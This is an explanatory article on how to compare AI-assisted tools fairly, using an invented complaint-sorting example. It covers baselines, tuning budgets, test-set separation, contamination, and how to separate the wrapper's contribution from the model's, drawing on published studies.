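# Fair comparisons for AI-assisted tools: baselines, fine-tuning versus prompting, and benchmark design

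## The parts of an AI-assisted tool and the claims made about it

An AI-assisted tool is a software product that does some of its work with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Examples include assistants that write computer code and programs that search case law for lawyers or answer questions from doctors. Their makers usually say that the new tool outperforms what came before it. Whether that claim holds depends on what they compared the tool with and whether both sides had the same chance to do well. This is an old worry in machine learning, but language models add a new difficulty because the company that sells a tool often did not build the model it relies on.

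### What a tool consists of

The model in an AI-assisted tool consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of calculation, and a long list of numbers called weights or parameters, which are set by training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found that most official definitions blur the line between a model and the system around it. It proposes counting only the trained parameters and their architecture as the model, which excludes a developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the system looks up. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the same line. It excludes even the filters that commonly ship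 with a model to screen its output, because NIST found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and exclude the others.

The wrapper is everything a tool's makers build around a model without changing its weights. It nearly always includes a prompt, the instructions given to the model, often with a few worked examples. It may include retrieval, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as drawing on other sources, such as web search results or a company's database, while producing an answer. The rest is ordinary software, which might pass the answer to another program or query the model again when the answer makes no sense. Agents, tools that work through a task over many steps, tend to have bigger wrappers. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five common components: an instruction to split the task into smaller goals, access to outside functions,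 a memory of earlier steps, a format for reasoning, and a prompt to reassess the work after each step. Turning each component on or off gives 2^5 = 32 different wrappers for the same model.

Some developers say "scaffold" where others say "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, gives both words broad and narrow senses. In testing, "harness" also means the software an evaluator uses to run models on a set of questions and grade the answers. It is simplest to use "harness" only for this testing software and to call the part built by the tool's makers the "wrapper".

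Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, by showing it examples of the task with good answers or by rewarding it when it answers well. This alters the model's weights, whereas a wrapper changes only what the model receives and what happens to its output afterwards. One way to tell the two apart is to remove all of the makers' text and software and send the model a bare question. The model will respond differently than it did before the makers began if they have fine-tuned it, but not if they have only built a wrapper. Some methods leave the original weights as they are and train a small extra set that joins in the calculation. That is still fine-tuning, since the extra numbers come from training and belong to the model. Many tools combine a fine-tuned model with further prompts and software. A bad prompt is just text, as Hugging Face points out, and a developer can change it and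 redeploy, whereas fixing a mistake in training means training again.

### An invented complaint sorter

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A company's clerks have always sorted written complaints by hand, sending each one to the right department, such as billing, deliveries or repairs. A vendor now offers a tool that picks the department using a language model rented from an AI company. The vendor has added a prompt that describes each department, a retrieval step that finds similar past complaints and where they were sent, and a check that rejects any answer that does not name a real department. The vendor has not changed the model's weights.

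The vendor tests the tool on 400 complaints that were not used to build it. The tool picks the right department for 312 of them, or 78%.

### Four claims and the comparison each one needs

A vendor with a figure like this will often make several claims in one breath, and they are not the same claim.

| Claim | Comparison it needs | For the complaint sorter |
|---|---|---|
| The tool does the task well | Its score on unseen examples against a standard set beforehand | 78% against the share the company decided it needs |
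| It beats what people would otherwise use | The tool and the real alternative on the same examples | The tool against the clerks, or against whatever else would do the sorting |
| The makers' own addition caused the gain | The tool with the addition and without it, all else equal | The full tool against the same model with a short, plain instruction |
| People do better work with it | People who have the tool against similar people who do not | Clerks with the tool against clerks who work as before |

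The 78% figure is direct evidence of how well the tool does the task, but it isn't enough on its own. The tool sent 88 of the 400 complaints to the wrong place. The company may accept that if each mistake causes a day's delay, but not if some of the 88 are reports of gas leaks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to set a test's purpose and define what it measures before they run it, because the definition limits what anyone can claim from the result. If the company decided in advance that 75% was good enough, and the 400 complaints resemble those it usually receives, the vendor can reasonably claim that the tool does the task well.

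The company can't yet support the claim that the tool beats the alternative, because nobody has measured the alternative. The tool's 78% would be a step backwards if the clerks get 85% right, and a large step forwards if they get 65% right. Research papers often lack this comparison too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recorded 305 papers that gave no human score on the task and 146 that gave one. The company's other alternatives include a general chatbot and a conventional sorting program with no language model.

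The vendor claims that its retrieval and careful prompt are what make the tool good. The headline figure can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how well the rented model would do with only one sentence of instruction and a list of departments. If the model would get 77% right, nearly all the skill came from the AI company, but if it would get 55%, the vendor has added a great deal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that a test of an agent always tests the model and the software around it together. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) reports that builders rarely know whether the retrieval, the model or the prompt most affects the quality of the answers. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) suggests running the whole system with and without retrieval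 to see how much retrieval contributes.

Researchers have been misled before by guessing why a tool works. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) re-ran three elaborate coding agents on 164 short programming problems, alongside some simple alternatives. One alternative asked the model again whenever its code failed the example tests, up to five times and with a little more randomness each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best elaborate agent, and one of the elaborate agents cost more than 50 times as much to run. Many people in the field had credited the agents' success to planning, reflection and debugging. But the papers that introduced the agents had not tested the simple alternatives, so it was still unclear whether those features explained the agents' success, at least on problems of this difficulty.

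The 78% gives the least support to the claim that people do better work with the tool, because no clerk took part in the test. Clerks who don't trust the tool may re-read every complaint and save no time. Clerks who trust it too much may accept a wrong suggestion on a complaint they would have sorted correctly themselves. Whether the tool helps depends on which complaints the 88 errors affect and what the clerks do about them. Even a trial with people in it can measure the wrong thing. A clerk who sorts twice as many complaints an hour but misdirects more of them is not clearly doing better work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes such as speed, or scores that reward fluent and wordy answers, because AI can raise them without improving the ability being studied.

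Calling a tool "better" can mean several things, and some can be true while others are false. A vendor might raise a weak model's accuracy from 55% to 78%, a substantial improvement, and still do worse than clerks who get 85% right. Another vendor's tool might easily beat the clerks even though its wrapper adds nothing, because the underlying model was good enough alone. A tool that is less accurate than the clerks could still help them if it gets the routine cases right and flags those where its confidence is low.

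### Baselines, tuning and test data

A baseline is the alternative that a tool's score is compared with. For the complaint sorter, it could be the clerks or the bare model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes three ways bias can enter the comparison: makers usually choose their own competitors, run the competitors' systems themselves, and decide which benchmarks to report. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a method for scoring the outputs.) These choices can skew the results even when makers act in good faith. The paper cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods. The reviewers found that 60 of the 76 papers understated how well the standard methods perform.

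The problem is often an unequal tuning budget, meaning the data, computation and effort that go into improving a system before its test. If a vendor spends three months on its own prompt and ten minutes on the bare model's prompt, part of any gap between them comes from the extra work. A fair comparison gives both sides a similar budget, or at least states both. Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Stoltz and colleagues report an attempt to replicate seven papers in which further training had apparently made models reason better. The replicators saw no improvement, and traced the apparent gains to reported scores for the models before that training that were far too low.

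The examples used to tune a system must be different from those used for its final score. Developers use a validation set to choose between versions of the system and keep back a separate test set for the final measurement. One reason for the separation is that picking the version with the best score favors versions that were lucky on those examples. Suppose the vendor writes 20 prompts, each of which would sort 78% of all future complaints correctly, and tries them all on the same 400 complaints. If the prompts make their mistakes independently of one another, the best of the 20 will on average score about 82%, four points above its true accuracy. Real prompts for a single model share many mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would not vanish.

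The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes evaluators make when they try to get the best out of a model. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the examples for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with a handful more for early experiments and no overlap between the groups. The number of tuning examples is usually what matters, so developers with a very large collection can tune on a smaller share of it.

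Careful splitting does not help if the model's training data already contained the test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Developers train language models on so much text that they often cannot be sure what is in it. Stoltz and colleagues give the example of a well-known set of school mathematics problems, one of which contains the sentence "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If a model receives only "Jerica is" and supplies the rest word for word, its training data very probably included the problem. The complaint sorter's test could be contaminated if customers had also posted their complaints on a public review site, where the company's replies named the department responsible. If the rented model had been trained on those replies, it would have an unfair advantage over a conventional program that learned only from the company's own files. Rudd and colleagues recommend private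 test examples, ideally collected after the model's training data ends.

### Why a buyer and a researcher choose different baselines

Suppose a rival vendor sells a complaint sorter built on a newer model, and it gets 84% right on the same 400 complaints. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between the two products. The company is buying a whole product, so it doesn't need to care whether the six extra points come from the rival's model or its wrapper. Its other baseline is what it would do if it bought nothing, which here means keeping the clerks. A new company with no clerks would need a different baseline.

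The same result is almost useless to a researcher who wants to know whether retrieving past complaints helps, because the model and the wrapper changed together. She needs to test one model with retrieval on and then off. Her answer may be of little use to the buyer, who may not be able to buy the combination she tested. Hugging Face notes that some commercial products are tightly coupled to their own provider's models.

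Kapoor and colleagues apply this distinction between evaluation for science and evaluation for procurement to cost. Researchers have good reason to leave prices out. Prices fall over time, and large providers can charge less, so a result in dollars would soon stop being comparable with later ones. Researchers therefore tend to hold training computation constant or report the size of the model. Those substitutes can mislead a buyer, who pays in money. In June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although a chart from Mixtral's developer showed their costs as about the same, measured by the number of parameters in use at a time. The buyer's comparison also goes out of date as prices and models change, but Kapoor and colleagues do not count that as a defect, since a buyer needs to know which model is the better purchase now.

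## Testing against a method without a language model

A score of 78% does not show that sorting complaints requires a language model. Programs sorted text by topic long before large language models existed, and a company can still run one on an ordinary computer at almost no cost. If such a program got 77% right, the company would be paying for a language model on every complaint to gain one percentage point. To find out whether the language model is worth paying for, the company needs to score a few simpler methods on the same 400 complaints.

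### Building the baselines

The simplest comparison is with a trivial predictor, a rule that ignores the input. For a sorting task, it usually gives the most common answer every time. Suppose billing receives more complaints than any other department, and 100 of the 400 test complaints belong there. Sending every complaint to billing gets 25% right, and other scores should be compared with that baseline. If 90% of the complaints were about billing, a tool that scored 90% might have no ability to sort them.

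A simple baseline is a cheap conventional method, properly tuned and run on the same data. For text, the usual choice is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts words and weights them by rarity, followed by logistic regression. In its basic form, TF-IDF gives each word in a complaint this weight:

weight = (number of times the word occurs in the complaint) × log(N / n)

N is the number of complaints in the training data, and n is the number that contain the word. Say the company has 4,000 past complaints with the correct department on record. The word "the" occurs in all of them, so its weight is log(1) = 0. "Refund" occurs in 200, so its weight is log(20), about 3.0, each time it appears. "Boiler" occurs in only 20, so its weight is log(200), about 5.3.

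Logistic regression then fits one number for every pair of word and department, so "boiler" might count strongly towards repairs and slightly against billing. To sort a new complaint, the program multiplies each word's weight by its number for a department and adds the results to get that department's total, s. It then divides each department's e^s by the sum of e^s over all departments to get probabilities, and picks the department with the highest probability.

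A program that relies on word counts can't apply what it learns from "Please refund me" to "I want my money back", because the two have no words in common. An embedding model solves this by converting a whole text into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator leaves that model unchanged, or "frozen", and trains only a small classifier on its output. Many embedding models are themselves small language models, but they don't generate text and need little computing power.

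The difference can be large. Vega Barajas (2026), in *A Durability and Cross-Language Transfer Benchmark for a Validated Teaching-Feedback Classification Protocol*, sorted 233 comments by students at a Mexican university into four themes. With the same kind of classifier on top, word counts scored 0.602 and frozen embeddings 0.744. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the items placed in a category belong there with how many of the category's items the program finds. A perfect score is 1.)

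Another candidate, based on the vendor's retrieval step, is a program that sends each new complaint where the most similar old one went, without using a language model.

The company should also score the method it uses now. Here that means the clerks, and comparing a tool with people creates other problems. If the answer key consists of the clerks' past decisions, for instance, they will score 100% by definition. Other companies may already have a sorting program with years of hand-written keyword rules, and that program could easily beat a textbook baseline.

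A fair comparison tests all of these methods on the same examples. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, could afford to run language models on only 1,000 of 9,567 test tickets, so he re-scored every conventional method on the same 1,000. The baselines also need a fair tuning budget. The vendor's tool looks up past complaints, so the simple baseline should train on those complaints too.

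Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, gave each conventional method 50 trials. In each trial, an automatic search tried one combination of settings, such as how many words to keep and whether to count pairs of words. The combination with the best validation score went on to the test, regardless of the others' test scores. An evaluator can't exactly match 50 automatic trials to three months of prompt-writing, because the trials use computing time and prompt-writing uses paid staff time. But conventional methods take so little computing to tune that an evaluator can usually continue until the validation score stops rising.

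### How much of the gain a simple baseline recovers

Suppose TF-IDF with logistic regression gets 296 of the 400 complaints right, or 74%. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, propose a single number for comparisons like this, which they call simple baseline strength:

strength = (simple baseline − trivial predictor) / (new method − trivial predictor)

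For the complaint sorter this is (74 − 25) / (78 − 25) = 49/53, or about 0.92, so the conventional program achieves 92% of the tool's gain over always answering "billing". A strength of 0 means the simple baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the new method. The formula also works for measures of error, where lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction change sign together. Strength has no units, so it can be compared between tasks with different scoring methods.

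However, the strength can make a large reduction in mistakes look small. If the trivial predictor scores 50% on a test, the simple baseline 98% and the new method 99%, the strength is 48/49, or 0.98, which makes the new method look almost pointless. Yet the simple baseline makes 200 mistakes in every 10,000 cases and the new method makes 100, so a company that has to apologise for every mistake would have half as many apologies to make. The complaint sorter has a lower strength, but it cuts its simple baseline's mistakes by only 15%, from 104 to 88 on 400 complaints.

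The result also depends on which trivial predictor the evaluator picks. Ellington and colleagues allow any fixed rule that has no parameters fitted to data, even if it looks at the input, so a short list of hand-written keywords would qualify. If that list sorted 60% of the complaints correctly, the strength would drop from 0.92 to 14/18, or 0.78, although neither the tool nor the simple baseline had changed. Publishing the three raw scores alongside the ratio is safer.

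A high score may also reflect an easy test. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish classifier for unsafe text, compared a fine-tuned neural model with TF-IDF and logistic regression. The neural model led by only about 4.3 points (0.911 to 0.868) on text like its training data, which suggested that particular words were enough to classify most of the text. Both did far worse on text from elsewhere, at 0.496 and 0.462. If most complaints in a test contain the word "invoice" or "delivery", word counts will do well on it, leaving little room to measure what else a language model can do.

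### Gains that shrank under a better baseline

Researchers have been adding missing baselines to other people's comparisons for years. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods for recommending items such as products and films, all from leading conferences, and could reproduce only seven. They then tuned much simpler methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, by trying 35 settings for each. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones.

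On one dataset, even a predictor that recommended the same popular items to everybody beat the neural method. Its top five included the item that the researchers had held back for each user 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The paper that introduced the neural method had omitted this comparison. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

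The review of equation-solving papers that Stoltz and colleagues cite is *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). It checked whether each paper compared methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether the standard method was efficient for the problem. Accuracy matters because a standard solver can also run faster if its user accepts a rougher answer, so a speedup at lower accuracy doesn't show that the new method is better. When McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, the standard method won seven. Papers with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains.

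In a more recent case from biology, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on very large collections of cell data. One task was to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when an experimenter boosts two genes at once. The baseline added the changes that boosting each gene alone had caused. All the deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

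One of the original papers included a linear baseline, but it was easy to beat because it apparently predicted no change for any gene it had not seen before. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried not to be unfair to the models in turn, and asked the models' developers to check their code.

That dispute is unresolved. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, again found that complex models did not consistently beat simple linear ones on broad trends, but the ranking changed with the measure. The model that best predicted overall activity was not the best at identifying which genes had responded. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, cites newer benchmarks with measures on which the pretrained models do perform better, and treats the question as open.

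### Baselines written by a language model

These re-evaluations required specialists who knew which simple methods to try. Ellington and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could do the specialists' work. They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each paper introduced a deep-learning method, for example to estimate how well a compound dissolves, or to use recordings of nerve signals to estimate how hard a finger is pressing.

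For each task, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 the training data and a description, and asked it for a reasonable baseline. It could write one script and run it once, for at most 30 minutes, on four ordinary processors with no internet access and no pretrained models. The researchers ran five separate attempts at every task and took the median score of the attempts that produced one.

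The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published score. Six tasks were below 50%, which pulled the mean down. All six supplied raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates instead of ready-made tables of measurements, although baselines did very well on some other tasks with the same kinds of input. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions, nearly always because of an ordinary bug. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

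Some of these baselines were not simple. The prompt did not specify a simple model, and the scripts stayed modest mainly because of limits on time and hardware. Of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, and 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The experiment therefore shows what a competent model can do in half an hour on limited hardware, but not that word counts or linear models would have been enough.

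The language model also had help from the task documentation, which it read on every attempt and which gave the published score in at least 23 of the 36 tasks. The score was of limited help because the model had no access to the test answers and only one run in which to aim for a target. An audit found no script that used the score.

The rest of the documentation may have mattered more. In a side experiment, the researchers withheld it and supplied the paper instead. The results matched on three of the four tasks that appeared in both experiments. On the fourth, the finger-force task, the strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15. Without the documentation, the model lacked the instruction to fit a separate decoder for each person and direction of movement.

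Claude Opus 5 may have been trained on some of the papers or datasets, but memory alone evidently did not let it do well on these tasks. In the same side experiment, which covered nine tasks, the median strength fell from 0.88 to 0.17 when the model had the paper's abstract but no training data. It fell only to 0.82 when the model had the data but not the paper.

The researchers compared their baselines with published scores without re-running the original methods, so their results on the 12 tasks do not refute 12 papers. For 13 tasks, they also compared a result from one split of the data with a single published number, which was sometimes an average over several splits. A method can also be useful for reasons other than accuracy, such as what it reveals about the biology. Still, a peer reviewer can now get a respectable baseline with half an hour of computing, which makes it harder to excuse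 a paper that has none.

### Cheap baselines against language-model methods

The 36 papers were about scientific prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about tools built on large language models. Podstawski's study is more direct, because it covers methods that use a language model to classify texts connected by links, such as scientific papers that cite one another or products that customers buy together. Podstawski took 24 tasks from three published studies and ran four baselines that need little compute on the same divisions of the data, or on reconstructions of them. For each task, Podstawski compared the baselines with the best score that the original study reported for any method with a language model.

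Two of the four baselines, TF-IDF with logistic regression and a small neural network on frozen embeddings, ignore the links between texts. The third adds the word counts of neighbouring texts to each text's own. The fourth, Correct & Smooth, starts from the TF-IDF predictions and measures their errors on the training texts. It passes the corrections along the links to neighbouring texts, then evens out the predictions across linked texts.

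| Baseline | Uses the links | Median gap to the language-model method | Language-model method significantly better (of 22 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | No | 5.5 points | 17 |
| TF-IDF with neighbours' word counts | Yes | 3.0 points | 16 |
| Correct & Smooth | Yes | 2.3 points | 12 |
| Small network on frozen embeddings | No | 2.8 points | 10 |

Correct & Smooth had the smallest median gap, at 2.3 points. It came within three points of the language-model method, or beat it, on 15 of the 24 tasks. One study reported no measure of variation, so only 22 tasks could be tested for significance. Language-model methods were significantly better than Correct & Smooth on 12 of them and significantly worse on one.

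Many of the gains are therefore real, and a few are large. On posts from Reddit, the language-model methods scored 70–71%, while Correct & Smooth scored 59–61%. On most other tasks the advantage is a few percentage points, and a buyer would have to decide whether that justifies the much higher cost of training and running a language model.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how much a language model appears to help. In one test on computer products, the best language-model method scored 89.5% and plain TF-IDF scored 65.3%, an apparent gain of 24 points. But the language-model method used the links between products, and plain TF-IDF did not. Correct & Smooth, a baseline that also uses the links, scored 88.0%, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from information that any method could have used.

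Podstawski also read the code that several research teams had released and found problems that aren't visible in the results tables. One team had tried a grid of settings and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. Podstawski repeated this procedure with simpler models and found that it inflated accuracy by 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most. This difference hardly matters on Reddit, but it is a noticeable part of a two-point lead.

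Another paper listed 32 baseline scores identical to those in an earlier paper, without citing it as their source. Copying scores is risky even when the test data are the same. Two papers reported 94.2% and 81.8% for the same method on the same split of a medical dataset, probably because they had set it up differently.

Petkar and colleagues reported that models reading only the text of papers in Cora, a popular collection of computer science papers, got about 29% of the categories right, and concluded that the citation links were enough to solve the task. But their released code took the texts and categories from two files that listed the papers in different orders, so most texts were paired with another paper's category. When Podstawski reproduced this error, TF-IDF with logistic regression scored 29.1%. With texts and categories matched correctly, the same method scored 80.9%.

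Podstawski could not establish whether the faulty code had produced the published result. Either way, comparison with a trivial predictor would have revealed a problem. Always choosing the largest category gets 30.4% right, and the published models did no better, even though they had the papers as input.

### Where language models clearly win

A language model's clearest advantage is that it can often work without labelled examples, which a conventional classifier needs. Vega Barajas had only 1,165 labelled student comments, including the 233 in the test. With so few, even the frozen embeddings scored at most 0.744 on themes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.886 from a prompt with category definitions and a few examples. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.854 with no examples. But a very small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 0.307 without examples,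 about half the TF-IDF score.

*NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark of sentiment in Nepali text, reports a similar result. Three commercial models scored between 0.882 and 0.896 with no training examples, while the best TF-IDF model scored 0.766. But a much smaller neural model, fine-tuned on the task, reached 0.877, and the best commercial model's lead over it was not statistically significant.

Language models also do better when the answer depends on the meaning of a whole text. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), the task was to identify which of three questions a passage had been written to answer. TF-IDF with boosted trees scored 0.35, barely better than guessing, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75. The simple baseline's low score also rules out a few telltale words having given the answers away.

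How long a language model keeps its advantage over a simpler method depends on how many labelled examples are available. In *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026) compared language models with Naive Bayes, an old method that uses word frequencies to pick the most likely category. On Amazon reviews, the best language models got 98.0% right, while Naive Bayes got 88.2% even after training on 10,000 reviews. On sorting news stories into four topics, Naive Bayes needed about 10,000 labelled stories to match a language model with 27 billion parameters (89.1% and 89.0%). Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per story, and the language model took over 13 seconds.

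Contamination may have raised the language model's score on the Amazon reviews, which have been public for years. On a sentiment test that the model was less likely to have seen in training, Naive Bayes scored 81.7% and the language model scored 73.0%.

A buyer can also combine the two methods. Sada and colleagues also used Naive Bayes for the Amazon reviews it could classify with high confidence and sent the remaining 43% to the language model. The combination got 97.2% right, compared with 97.8% for the language model alone. A company with thousands of past complaints could do the same, and should perhaps use that combination as its baseline.

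Comparisons can also be unfair to language models. In Gupta's study of IT support tickets, TF-IDF with logistic regression sent 84.7% of the tickets to the right category, while the best language model managed 47.7%. The conventional program had trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. The language models got only the names of the eight categories and at most 24 examples, with no explanation of what labels like "Miscellaneous" or "Administrative rights" covered. They were also small or inexpensive models, well short of the strongest available in 2026. Gupta warns against reading the gap as purely a difference in capability. A tool like the complaint sorter, which describes every department and looks up similar past cases, would be at much less of a disadvantage.

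Flaws in the data can also inflate the scores of conventional methods, which can make a good AI-assisted tool look worse than it is. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev, 2026) compared programs that rated how serious a software bug was from the text of the report. TF-IDF models scored 0.430–0.489, two language models given no training examples scored 0.305–0.321, and fine-tuned versions of those language models scored 0.485–0.526. However, 8% of the test reports were word-for-word copies of training reports. Removing the copies lowered the TF-IDF scores by up to 0.031 and hardly affected the language models.

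### Tasks with no useful conventional baseline

All of these tasks have a fixed list of answers or a number to predict. If the vendor's next product writes replies to complaints, logistic regression will have no list to choose from. *Reading Between the Lines* had this problem when, besides the multiple-choice test, it had models write the original question without options to choose from. Its TF-IDF baseline covered only the multiple-choice version. The lead of 0.75 to 0.35 there can't show how much better a language model's written answers are than a simpler method's, because the study didn't test a simpler method on the written version.

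Forcing a conventional method into a test it doesn't suit, just to have a baseline to beat, would be worse than having no baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they tested whether models could predict surprising combined effects of two genes. Their additive baseline assumes there are no surprises, so they couldn't use it for this test. They used a baseline that predicts no change instead, and none of the deep-learning models beat it.

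Most writing tasks also allow a comparison with a method that uses no language model. A company could send every customer the same polite template, or reuse the reply that a clerk wrote to the most similar past complaint, and ask readers who don't know the source to rate the results. If they rate the template as highly as the tool's replies, the company has learned something useful for very little money. A clear win over the template proves less, because almost any current language model could probably beat it with a one-line instruction. A model prompted this way is usually the harder baseline for a writing tool.

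## Separating the wrapper's contribution from the model's

The vendor of the complaint sorter rents its language model from an AI company, and its customers could rent the same model. Suppose a customer sends the model each of the 400 test complaints with a list of departments and one sentence of instruction, and it gets 62% right. The vendor's tool gets 78%, so the vendor can advertise a gain of 16 points over the bare model. But hardly anyone would keep using a one-sentence prompt. A fairer test adds the ordinary improvements that a competent user would make, one at a time, and measures how much of the tool's lead is left.

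### A ladder of comparisons

Suppose the tool calls the model three times for each complaint: to write a search query, to pick the most useful of the past complaints that the search finds, and to choose a department. The evaluator works up to the full tool like this:

| System | Correct | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a one-line prompt | 62% | |
| Model with a carefully written prompt | 70% | 8 points |
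| The same, with the tool's documents and software | 75% | 5 points |
| The same, with the tool's spending used on repeated attempts | 77% | 2 points |
| Full tool | 78% | 1 point |

The careful prompt describes each department and includes a few worked examples. It should get as much tuning as the vendor's prompt. In the next row, an ordinary search adds the most similar past complaints to the prompt, and the vendor's check screens the answers. The past complaints matter a good deal. The word-counting program that trained on them got 74%, so it would beat the carefully prompted model that had never seen them.

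The model now has the same material as the tool, but it answers in one call and the tool uses three. To match the tool's spending, the evaluator asks the model three times and takes the most common answer. Calls differ in length, so matching tokens, the words and word fragments by which providers charge, is more accurate. Only the last percentage point depends on the vendor's particular way of using its three calls, and that is four complaints out of 400, which could easily be luck.

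The vendor still deserves some credit for the other 15 points. It wrote a good prompt and thought to look up past complaints, and a customer who lacked the time or skill to do either would gain a lot from the tool. But those points are not evidence that the vendor's design is better than anyone else's.

The gains in the middle of the table also depend on the order in which the evaluator added the components. Past complaints give the model some of the same information as a careful prompt, so if the evaluator had added the complaints first, they might have raised the score by nine points and the prompt by only four. An ablation, which removes one component from the finished tool, can give different figures. If two components do the same job, removing either one barely lowers the score, but removing both lowers it sharply.

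### Better prompts and plainer retrieval

An elaborate wrapper can easily look good when it is compared with a weak prompt. In *Challenging SAMRE* (2025), Burleigh re-tested SAMRE, a method for getting a language model to judge which of two answers is better. The model plays two advocates, who each defend one answer over several rounds, and a judge, who scores them. SAMRE's inventors had reported gains of about 6–8% over a plain judging prompt.

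Burleigh suspected that the plain prompt was the problem. It had the model add up its own scores, although language models often make arithmetic mistakes. It also had the model judge how well each answer dealt with its opponent's points, although the answers weren't written for a debate. Burleigh's replacement had the model write a short analysis before each score and used ordinary code for the arithmetic. Burleigh also ran it for as many rounds as the debate and averaged the scores.

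On 300 pairs of answers, verdicts from the weak prompt matched those of human judges 62.8% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the debate and 68.4% for the better prompt. The debate therefore scored 4.2 points above the weak prompt but 1.4 points below the better one. The 1.4-point gap is only about four pairs, so the result suggests that the debate has no clear advantage over the better prompt but is little evidence that it is worse.

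The re-test also has flaws. In Burleigh's published code, the weak prompt contains the word "question" where the text of the question should be, so the judge given that prompt apparently never saw the question. The advocates' prompt omits their own earlier arguments in the same way. The weak prompt and the debate might both do better if these errors were corrected.

Simple retrieval can also beat more elaborate methods. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) tested two multi-stage systems that answer questions about long documents. RAPTOR groups related passages, summarises each group, summarises the summaries, and searches the resulting tree. ReadAgent divides the document into pages, writes a gist of each, and uses the gists to select pages to reread.

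The baseline cuts the document into pieces of at most 100 tokens and ranks them by similarity to the question. It takes the highest-ranked pieces until it reaches a fixed token budget, then puts them back in their original order. With GPT-4o and a budget of 30,000 tokens, this method got 93.1% on multiple-choice questions about documents that averaged 184,000 tokens. It beat both multi-stage systems by two to eight points, even though one of them, ReadAgent, used 86,000 tokens on average. Restoring the original order, rather than leaving the pieces in order of similarity, raised the score from 87.8% to 93.1% with almost no extra computation.

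Laitenberger and colleagues also ran RAPTOR's retrieval without the summaries, and it consistently did better. Summaries made sense when models could read only short texts, but GPT-4o could read the original passages, which include details that summaries leave out. A wrapper that compensates for a weakness in one model may make a later model perform worse. The study covered only multiple-choice and short-answer questions about single documents, so summaries may still help with questions that span many documents.

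### Why repeated attempts raise scores

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. If some test can recognise a right answer, a tool can keep trying until an answer passes. When each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

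If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, although neither the model nor the prompt has improved. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a competitive programming system whose success rate rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Applying the formula to the average p over many problems overestimates the success rate, because p varies between problems and more attempts don't help where p is zero.

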